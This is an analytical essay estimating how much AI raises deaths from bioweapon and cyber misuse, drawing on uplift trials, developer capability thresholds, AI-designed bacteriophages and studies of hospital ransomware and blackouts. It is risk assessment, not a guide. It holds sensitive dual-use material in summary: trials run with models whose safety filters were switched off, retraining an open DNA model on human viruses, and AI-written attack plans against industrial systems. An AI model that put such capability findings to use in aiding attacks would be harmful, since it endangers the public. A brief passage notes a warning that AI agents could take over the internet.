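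Thorstad (2023) argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that Ord gave far too little support for the 1 in 30 estimate. Ord discussed progress in biotechnology, accidental releases from laboratories, the Soviet weapons programme and the growing number of people who can work with pathogens. Thorstad accepts many of these facts but argues they show only that serious outbreaks are possible. A long US government study of risky virus research, for example, never mentions the possibility of extinction, and the largest outbreak it models has 80 million casualties.

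Thorstad also objects to how Ord used the historical cases. Ord described the Soviet programme's 9,000 scientists and tons of stockpiled smallpox and plague, but did not mention a leading expert's view that it never produced a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle. Ord also presented Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Even if it were true, it would show only that such a motive exists, and Ord needed to show that advances in biology will soon give such groups the means.

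Readers of the post replied that past evidence is a poor guide to technology that does not exist yet. One commenter pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023. The Soviet programme's failures with 1980s science are similarly weak evidence of how a programme with much better tools would fare. Another commenter answered that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, and that Ord's figure still seemed arbitrary.

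Thorstad is right that a possible future danger does not justify an estimate as high as 1 in 30. But the near-termist argument does not depend on extinction, since an outbreak with 80 million casualties would be a catastrophe for people alive today. The reply about 2085 also does little to weaken this version of the argument, which concerns AI systems that exist now or will exist within a few years.

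Thorstad's case is more damaging where he quotes a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who concluded that a bioterrorist would most likely use an imperfect strain, spread it crudely and kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume. Righetti partly allows for this by assuming that only one released virus in five causes an epidemic. Experts have little direct evidence for that proportion, and those in the 2025 survey split into two camps over whether any suitable virus design exists. If the true proportion were one in fifty, his median estimate with AI assistance would fall from 14,000 deaths a year to 1,400.

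## Checking whether AI gives attackers the help assumed

The deaths that Righetti's model attributes to AI depend almost entirely on its assumption that AI makes many more people able to produce a virus. In his AI scenario, laboratory success rates double for biologists with doctorates, rise from 1% to 11% for science and engineering graduates, and rise twentyfold for everyone else. Nobody can ethically test these figures by asking people to make a dangerous virus, so researchers have run trials with harmless substitutes or computer-based tasks, and AI developers have assessed their own models.

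### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Parry and colleagues later showed its result to their forecasters. Righetti, whose assumption the trial tested, was one of its two senior authors.

In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about four fifths studied science or engineering. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

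Over eight weeks, the participants had 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew what they had to achieve but received no instructions. Their five tasks together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

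The success rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial team.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
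| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Nine completions are too few for a precise comparison. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

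The trial is more informative about very large effects. The same counts put AI's effect on the completion rate between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. Righetti's first threshold was a rise of 10 points within three months, for a virus as complex as influenza. A rise that large looks unlikely even for the simpler virus used in the trial. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not crossed his threshold, though 156 hours is only about a month of full-time work and a longer trial might have ended differently.

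Most forecasters had expected higher success rates. Parry and colleagues report median forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Virologists expected 40% and 30%, and superforecasters 16% and 8%. A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 completions in the AI group instead of four, so the trial clearly refutes that forecast. Chance could explain the gap between the internet group's result and the 12% forecast. The trial also doesn't quite refute the forecast that the success rate would be 2.25 times as high with AI as without it.

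### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The model's estimate is that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 86%.

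The statistical model, which allows for differences in skill between participants, estimates a factor of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Righetti's parameter is the share of people who can produce a virus, so 1.32 is the better figure to put into his model. Applying a factor of 1.42 to each of the three core tasks would give almost 2.9, but only if the tasks were independent, and they were not. Multiplying the internet group's three core success rates gives about 1%, yet nearly 7% of the group finished all three tasks. The same people tended to succeed repeatedly, partly because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture.

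Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. With more time, some people in the AI group might have finished the tasks.

The trial's 6.6% baseline is well above Righetti's 1%, but this does not show that his figure is too low. The participants had a laboratory, materials and wages, and attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, whereas he assumed that most people who tried this alone would soon give up. The difference does affect how to read his threshold, because a ten-point rise is an uplift of 2.5 from a baseline of 6.6% but an uplift of 11 from a baseline of 1%. A future trial that found a ten-point rise on easy tasks would therefore not by itself justify an elevenfold increase in the model.

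### Why the help was small, and whether newer models give more

The participants' records suggest two explanations. One is that written advice conveys manual skill poorly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI found it less helpful at the end than in the second week. The other is that the advice was often wrong. AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning it frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Cloning was the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

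Better models would help more with the second problem than the first. They could remove many of the errors in cloning, one of the two core tasks that most people failed. This is the main reason not to apply the 2025 result directly to models from late 2026.

Poor use of AI may also have held participants back. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture. In a post for the research organization METR (2026), Righetti argued that trials like this one may underestimate what AI makes possible, because users take time to learn and other developers take months to build tools around a new model. He also noted that it is not yet clear whether such trials produce underestimates or overestimates.

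The results may also overstate how much AI helps real attackers. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. They also used models with the safety filters switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

No public randomized trial appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. METR estimates that the first trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months.

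Earlier laboratory studies cannot fill the gap because they were rare and either had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic-engineering task with either an AI model or the internet alone. The pilot was useful mainly for learning how to run such studies.

After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected modest increases, to a 7% success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat of the study and 11% by 2030. But forecasters had overestimated AI in the laboratory and underestimated it on written tests, so their forecasts are weak evidence either way.

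### Much larger gains at the computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a far larger effect. The study, a project of the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and others, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

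Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert results. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

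Novices using AI often did worse than the AI models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, almost twice the novices' score. An attacker who learned to use AI well, or trusted it more, might therefore gain more from it than these participants did.

The exception among the eight sets was a virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is not very reliable. If their explanation is right, AI helped on other tasks partly by finding information that a determined person could eventually find without it.

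Participants in both studies used largely the same generation of models, so better AI does not explain why one study found a large effect and the other a small one. The likelier explanation is that participants answered questions in one and did experiments in the other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026), a review, reaches this conclusion. It finds that AI does help, but mainly with digital work, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

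Older models had given little help even with planning. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved answers about creating biological threats slightly at most. They also cite a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without AI. If Righetti's first threshold is about laboratory work and the second is about planning, AI has probably come much closer to the second.

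### Whether hands-on skill will remain a barrier

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for skills learned by practice and hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Some specialists believe that lacking these skills will stop novices however good AI's advice becomes, while others think this barrier is overrated. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that takes the second view and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

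People can fail even with accurate guidance, and the 2025 trial partly supports each side. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and the researchers had expected most novices to fail at it. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seems to have raised that share. This suggests people can pick up some of the skill from videos and practice. More than four fifths of each group failed at the other two core tasks, though wrong advice may explain some of the failures at cloning.

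Automation could make the dispute less important. In three experiments reported by Chan and colleagues, an AI model wrote programs that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. Another system looked after living cells about as well as people do. An attacker using such equipment would need less manual skill, but would have to get access to it without raising suspicion. For the near future, that makes automation more useful to people who already work in laboratories than to novices at home.

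### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new types of weapon. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

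CB-1 resembles Righetti's scenario for science graduates. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This is mainly a precaution. In its assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has conservatively treated recent models as if they do. Anthropic also gives no number for "significantly". An uplift of two might qualify as well as an uplift of eleven, so the CB-1 decision does not confirm Righetti's figure.

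OpenAI had taken a similar step earlier, in July 2025, when it decided in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* to treat that product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and to apply the matching safeguards. That same summer, novices with AI did no better at the core laboratory tasks than those without it. Companies evidently apply safeguards well before anyone has demonstrated large uplift in practice, which is sensible if safeguards take months to build.

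Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. Biology experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. No expert has rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale as large as tenfold, rarely produced new ideas, and offered optimistic plans that it revised only when challenged.

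Anthropic described the CB-2 decision for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 as much less clear than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thought Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

These are one company's assessments of its own products, and they depend heavily on judgment. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that most of the case rests on exercises with human experts rather than on automated tests. That may be unavoidable, because these tests no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology troubleshooting test, while experts scored 22%.

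The next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to design research on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no design scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

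### AI-designed viruses

The designs in that exercise existed only on paper, but other researchers have used AI to design viruses that work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments that used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA sequences instead of text, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Sixteen of the resulting viruses were viable. Their genomes differed substantially from known ones, though a later analysis found that Evo 2's working designs stay within a narrow range of relatives of known viruses.

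This is a real advance, since a virus works only if all its parts work together, but it is still far from a weapon. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and the one used as the starting point is small. A virus that could cause a pandemic would also need to replicate in humans, spread between them and evade their immune systems. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in an experiment.

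The developers of Evo 2 tried to prevent such uses by excluding viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognize variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This matters because many specialized biology models are freely available. In one survey, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

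AI-designed viruses are mainly relevant to two estimates in Righetti's model, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic and how many people it kills, as in his scenario where AI helps attackers identify a more dangerous virus. They do not show that more people can produce such a virus. The people best placed to use a new design can already build and test viruses.

### Whether moderately skilled attackers gain more than novices

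Trials with novices may test the wrong people. Chan and colleagues think that someone with basic university training in biology may benefit more than a complete beginner, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A specialist in a neighboring field can use AI to fill particular gaps. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment, so better information is more likely to give them practical ability.

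Developers' tests provide some evidence for this. Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using AI and had each team spend 16 hours planning a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. In other tests, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. But the crop-disease exercise was small and involved only planning, and even the generalists had doctorates.

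In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues did not find that prior experience of biology changed how much AI helped with cell culture. But the trial was a poor test of this, because it excluded anyone with substantial experience and so compared novices only with slightly more experienced novices.

Novices outnumber biologists, but biologists account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. If AI doubled the biologists' success rate and helped nobody else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 0.27%. To add as much risk by helping only science graduates, AI would have to make them almost five times as likely to succeed.

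A near-termist should therefore not conclude that AI adds little risk just because it gave novices little help in a trial. Trained people are also likely to benefit from a new model first, so waiting for novices to succeed would give a late warning. In the METR post, Righetti calls for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. These studies are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ from one another more than novices do.

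### Whether intent is the main limit

Another objection is that ability matters less than motive. Nearly all of Righetti's interviewees considered the motive to carry out an attack exceptionally rare. On this view, AI could make many more people capable of an attack without causing more attacks, because hardly any of them would try.

Rare intent explains why the baseline risk is low. It also reduces the added risk, because the model multiplies willingness by ability. If the true willingness is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, every figure for deaths falls by 90%. But rare intent protects people less as more of them become able to attack. If AI removed every technical and practical obstacle for everyone who could afford an attempt, Righetti's baseline figures for willingness would imply about 2.6 capable attempts a year, compared with one every 130 years without AI. At a tenth of that willingness,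 there would still be about one every four years.

The forecasters seem to give weight to both limits. Parry and colleagues asked them to forecast the risk of a large human-caused outbreak under different results of a future trial. The median forecast was 1.3% if half the novices completed the core tasks with AI, and 0.3% if only 5% did. A tenfold increase in the novices' success rate thus raised the forecast risk about fourfold. This may be partly because the forecast includes laboratory accidents, which novices with AI would do little to increase.

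There is little evidence about actual users. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Much legitimate research also fits that description, so the cases do not establish that anyone intended harm. They do show that trained scientists can be among the users who concern a developer, and the trials with novices leave them out.

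### Values of uplift to use

The table applies several levels of uplift to Righetti's model, with each epidemic assumed to kill 2.5 million people. Willingness stays at his baseline because no trial has measured how AI changes it.

| Uplift in laboratory success | Yearly risk | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0 |
| 1.32 for everyone (pooled estimate for the core tasks) | 0.20% | 1,200 |
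| 2 for biologists, none for others | 0.27% | 2,900 |
| 2.35 for everyone (top of the pooled range) | 0.36% | 5,200 |
| 2 for biologists, 5 for others | 0.42% | 6,600 |
| 2 for biologists, 11 for science graduates, 20 for others (Righetti) | 0.68% | 13,200 |

If everyone except the biologists also became twice as willing to try, the added deaths would be 30% to 100% higher, depending on the row.

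The trial supports an uplift between about 0.7 and 2.35 for novices using the models of mid-2025, with 1.3 as the best single estimate. It gives no direct estimate for biologists, so a doubling for them is plausible but untested. Nobody has measured the uplift from the models of late 2026 in a laboratory. Their better scores on written tests and the removal of some errors could justify an uplift above 2.35 for novices, and 5 is a reasonable cautious estimate. Righetti's figures of 11 and 20 remain possible for future models, but nobody has observed an uplift close to either in a laboratory.

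Even unlikely higher values add to expected deaths. If someone gave a 60% probability to the row for 1.32, 30% to the row with 5 for novices and 10% to Righetti's row, they would expect about 4,000 added deaths a year, a third of them from Righetti's row.

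## Estimating deaths from cyberattacks and other weapons

The misuse argument also relies on weapons other than viruses and on attacks on infrastructure. Deaths from cyberattacks are easier to study than deaths from engineered epidemics, because criminals have attacked hundreds of health care providers and tens of millions of people have lived through large blackouts.

### How a cyberattack can kill

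Cyberattacks kill mainly by stopping services that people depend on. When ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays) hits a hospital, staff can lose patient records, scans, laboratory results and telephones at once. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found two groups of patients at particular risk. People with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries can die if treatment comes minutes or hours late. People with cancer or diabetes often depend on computerized treatment and can decline quickly without it.

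Blackouts endanger people who use electric medical devices at home and people who burn fuel indoors for heat or light. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) links four of the eight officially reported deaths to improvised sources of heat, light and power. Extreme weather adds to the danger because heating or air conditioning stops when people need it most.

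An attack on a water utility can cut off the supply or make it unsafe to drink. If the utility notices in time, it can tell customers to boil their water, which should prevent most of the illness.

The worst cases involve several services failing together. A long blackout can disrupt water, transport, food supplies and hospitals, so more people need help while fewer can get it. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone et al., 2023) estimates that a blackout in Phoenix, Arizona, during a heat wave would lead to about 817,000 emergency department visits. The city's emergency departments have fewer than 3,000 beds.

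### Deaths after ransomware attacks on hospitals

The best estimate of hospital deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of cyberattacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers used records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, to compare patients who were in a hospital when an attack began with patients who had left it in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on any given date tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at similar hospitals that were not attacked and subtracted that difference.

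The attacks raised the share of these patients who died in hospital by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. The usual share was about 3.7%, so this was a relative increase of 34% to 38%. The lower estimate is imprecise, as the standard error that Neprash and colleagues report implies a range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. According to Straw and colleagues, the central estimates amount to 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month.

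Some of these patients may have had little time left. An earlier version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, also counted deaths up to 30 days after a hospital stay and found no similar increase. The attacks may have hastened some deaths by only a few weeks, or the longer measure may have been too imprecise to detect the effect. A near-termist who counts years of life rather than lives would give these deaths less weight than those of younger people in an epidemic.

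Nearby hospitals take in most of the patients whom an attacked hospital turns away. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in those nearby hospitals, but the effect on particular emergencies can still be severe. Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who went to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Cardiac arrests make up a small part of hospital work, so survival can fall this sharply with little change in the overall death rate.

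Investigators rarely confirm that an attack killed a particular patient. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues report that the attack led to 170 cases of harm and one confirmed death. Official reports probably miss some deaths, since some hospital workers wrote online that they feared losing their jobs if they reported problems during an attack. The statistical estimate avoids this difficulty because nobody has to identify the cause of each death.

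### Deaths in blackouts

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on April 28, 2025. To find deaths that officials had not linked to the blackout, Konstantinoudis and Riou used daily records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without it. Their model accounted for temperature, season, public holidays and COVID-19. Epidemiologists call deaths above this prediction excess deaths.

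Spain had 167 excess deaths by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a 95% range from 28 to 300. Women aged 85 or over accounted for more than half. Portugal had no clear increase. Over the whole week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou think some very frail people may have died only days earlier than they otherwise would have. Spain's routine monitoring of deaths also supports the early rise. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* reports 84 and 83 excess deaths on the two days after the blackout.

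Other blackouts have killed more people relative to the population affected. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 excess deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout, an increase of 28%. The city had about eight million residents, so its deaths per person were roughly three times Spain's. For smaller outages in New York City between 2002 and 2014, Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a 2% to 6% increase in deaths over the next one to three days.

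All these blackouts were short, and the weather was mostly mild. To estimate the effect of extreme heat, Stone and colleagues simulated a five-day heat wave in three American cities, with a complete blackout for the first two days and power gradually returning over the next three. They estimated the temperature each resident would experience at home, then used past data on heat and mortality to estimate how many would die.

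| City | Heat deaths with power | Heat deaths in a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 19 | 13,250 |

Phoenix is so different because its heat wave reaches 45°C and almost everyone there relies on air conditioning. The estimate amounts to 0.9% of the city's population. It assumes that everyone stays at home and nobody organizes an evacuation or brings in generators for cooling centers. Those assumptions almost certainly make it too high for a blackout limited to one city. But the model leaves out overwhelmed hospitals, which would increase deaths.

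Stone and colleagues compare the result with deaths among homeless people in the Phoenix area, 1.6% of whom died of heat-related causes in 2021. This shows that extreme heat can kill people at such a rate, but it only weakly supports the model, because those deaths occurred over a whole warm season and the people may have been less healthy to begin with.

### What AI has changed by late 2026

AI now helps people attack infrastructure. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on American water systems in August 2026. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a type of device that had played a key role in those attacks. Around the time the water system attacks began, hackers backed by Iran reportedly broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days.

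The physical effects were limited. Water pressure changed in some American towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The British shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialized equipment, which once might have required studying manuals or buying the device. They said it had not fundamentally changed how hackers break in.

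Tests by Frenos, a cybersecurity company, suggest that some models can do much of the planning. Sabin, in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026), reports that Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to an objective. In 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan, the results varied enormously:

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a complete plan |
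|---|---|
| Three most successful models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The 36.2% result matters because developers cannot monitor or block the use of an open-weight model. The tests may understate what skilled attackers could get from these models, since Frenos used a fairly simple setup. But an attack plan may not work in practice, and companies that sell security products benefit when customers worry about attacks. Frenos did not name the models, which makes its results hard to check.

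The reported results do not measure uplift either, because they include no comparison with people who planned attacks without AI. A 90% success rate would mean a large uplift if skilled people without AI succeeded 10% of the time, but almost none if they succeeded 85% of the time. The uplift for novices is probably large, but we can't estimate its size from these tests.

Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, forecast in November 2026 that the country would likely face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028 (ABC News, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, 2026). In its annual report, the center says it expects AI mostly to improve and expand existing attack methods. Horne's forecast doesn't include an estimate of how many people the attacks would kill.

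Data on actual crime give less reason for alarm. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026, Financial Times) reports that in the nine months to September 2026, the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted 7,500 attacks in which criminals stole data to sell or hold for ransom. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but the company found no case in which AI ran the attack automatically.

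These attacks also rose before 2026, from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36% a year. At the pace of the first nine months, 2026 would end with about 10,000, an increase of 41%. That is only slightly faster than the earlier trend, although AI may have contributed to its later years.

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* can be compatible with Orange's finding, despite the apparent contradiction, because an attack is linked to AI even if the criminal only used a chatbot to write a deceptive email and a person did everything else. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Wilson that hackers mostly use AI for this kind of deception. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security companies lack the staff to deal with a rise in attacks that they attribute to AI, while others dispute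 this account.

AI can contribute to disruptions without being misused. Wilson describes failures in November 2026 that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries and grounded all US air traffic. US officials blamed a rush to install software updates after AI had helped organizations find flaws faster than they could safely fix them. Nobody intended harm, so any resulting deaths would not count as deaths from misuse. Wilson also cites a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents could soon be capable of taking over the internet. That would not be misuse either if nobody had directed the agents to do it.

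### What it would take to add 12,000 deaths a year

In Righetti's model of attacks by individuals, AI adds 12,000 deaths a year to the median estimate. The table shows how many extra cyberattacks AI would have to cause to have the same effect. The heat-wave rows count only the deaths caused by the loss of power.

| Event | Estimated deaths per event | Extra events a year for 12,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
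| Ransomware attack on one US hospital | 0.5 | 24,000 |
| Blackout like New York City's in 2003 | 90 | 133 |
| Two-day blackout in Detroit during a heat wave | 114 | 105 |
| Blackout like Spain's in 2025 | 167 | 72 |
| Two-day blackout in Phoenix during a heat wave | 13,231 | 0.9 |

The hospital figure is the 69 to 76 deaths divided by the 148 attacked hospitals in the published study. McGlave and colleagues reported that the 163 hospitals in their earlier version were about 4% of all those in the United States, which implies a total of about 4,000. To cause 12,000 deaths, attackers would have to disrupt each one six times a year. The estimate covers only Medicare patients, but even if an equal number of other patients died, attackers would still have to disrupt every hospital three times a year.

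A more realistic calculation starts from the observed rate of about 12 Medicare deaths a year. If just as many other patients die, attacks are now ten times as common as in 2016–2021, and half of them would not happen without AI, then AI would add 120 deaths a year in the United States. If the worldwide figure were ten times as high, the total would be 1,200 a year. That is a tenth of the 12,000, even with several generous guesses, but it equals the number of annual deaths that Righetti's model gives if AI makes people only 1.32 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory.

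Attacks on many hospitals at once could be worse than this calculation implies, because patients would have nowhere else to go. WannaCry, a self-spreading program, infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. If a similar attack disabled all 4,000 American hospitals and killed ten people at each, 40,000 people would die. AI would have to raise the yearly probability of such an attack by 30 percentage points to add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

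Attackers would need to cause a blackout on the scale of Spain's more than once a week. A single blackout in Phoenix would be enough only if it happened during a severe heat wave and the city received no help. If AI raised the yearly chance of such a disaster by one percentage point, that would add about 130 expected deaths a year.

Real attacks on power grids have fallen well short of this. ABC News reports that an attack on Poland's grid in December 2025, which Britain and EU countries blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. At the death rate from New York's 2003 blackout, about six of them would have died. A long outage in freezing weather could have killed many more.

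### Why costly attacks usually kill few people

Cyberattacks cost British organizations almost $20 billion a year, according to National Cyber Security Centre figures reported by ABC News. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $260 million in direct losses and hurt its suppliers. But people can wait for a car, and the company can make up at least some of the lost production later. Theft can be even more expensive without endangering anyone. Wilson reports that hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026.

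How many people a cyberattack kills depends on whether it cuts off something they need immediately and cannot get elsewhere. Most businesses don't provide anything like that, and those that do often have backup equipment or neighbors who can help, as when nearby hospitals take in diverted patients. The outages are also usually short. McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals returned to their normal number of patients within two or three weeks.

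Criminals mostly want money, which gives them little reason to cause mass deaths. They still have a reason to endanger patients, because a threat to patients' lives can persuade a hospital to pay. Straw and colleagues describe a shift from stealing data toward deliberately disrupting care for this reason. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports on an open letter whose more than 100 signatories warn that AI-enabled attacks could soon put hospitals at risk. More attacks on hospitals would kill more patients, but attacks would have to increase enormously for the deaths to rival those expected from epidemics.

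### What a rare, very long outage would change

The estimates so far cover disruptions lasting hours, days or a few weeks. In longer outages, deaths could grow much faster than in proportion to the outage's length, because hospitals can run on generators only until the fuel runs out, and households can live on stored food and medicine only for a while. These reserves would be gone after several weeks, and if the outage were country-wide, few unaffected places could send help.

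A rare event of this kind could account for most of the expected deaths from cyberattacks, just as the worst epidemics account for most of those from biological attacks. The table shows how many people such an event would have to kill to add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

| Increase in yearly probability due to AI | Deaths needed in each outage |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 120 million |
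| 0.1 percentage points | 12 million |
| 1 percentage point | 1.2 million |

If people died at the rate that Stone and colleagues estimated for Phoenix, an outage would have to affect about 130 million people to kill 1.2 million. Most places are cooler than Phoenix, so heat alone would kill a smaller share of their people. But lack of clean water, food and medical care could kill many more over several months. We can't estimate how many from the short blackouts in Spain and New York.

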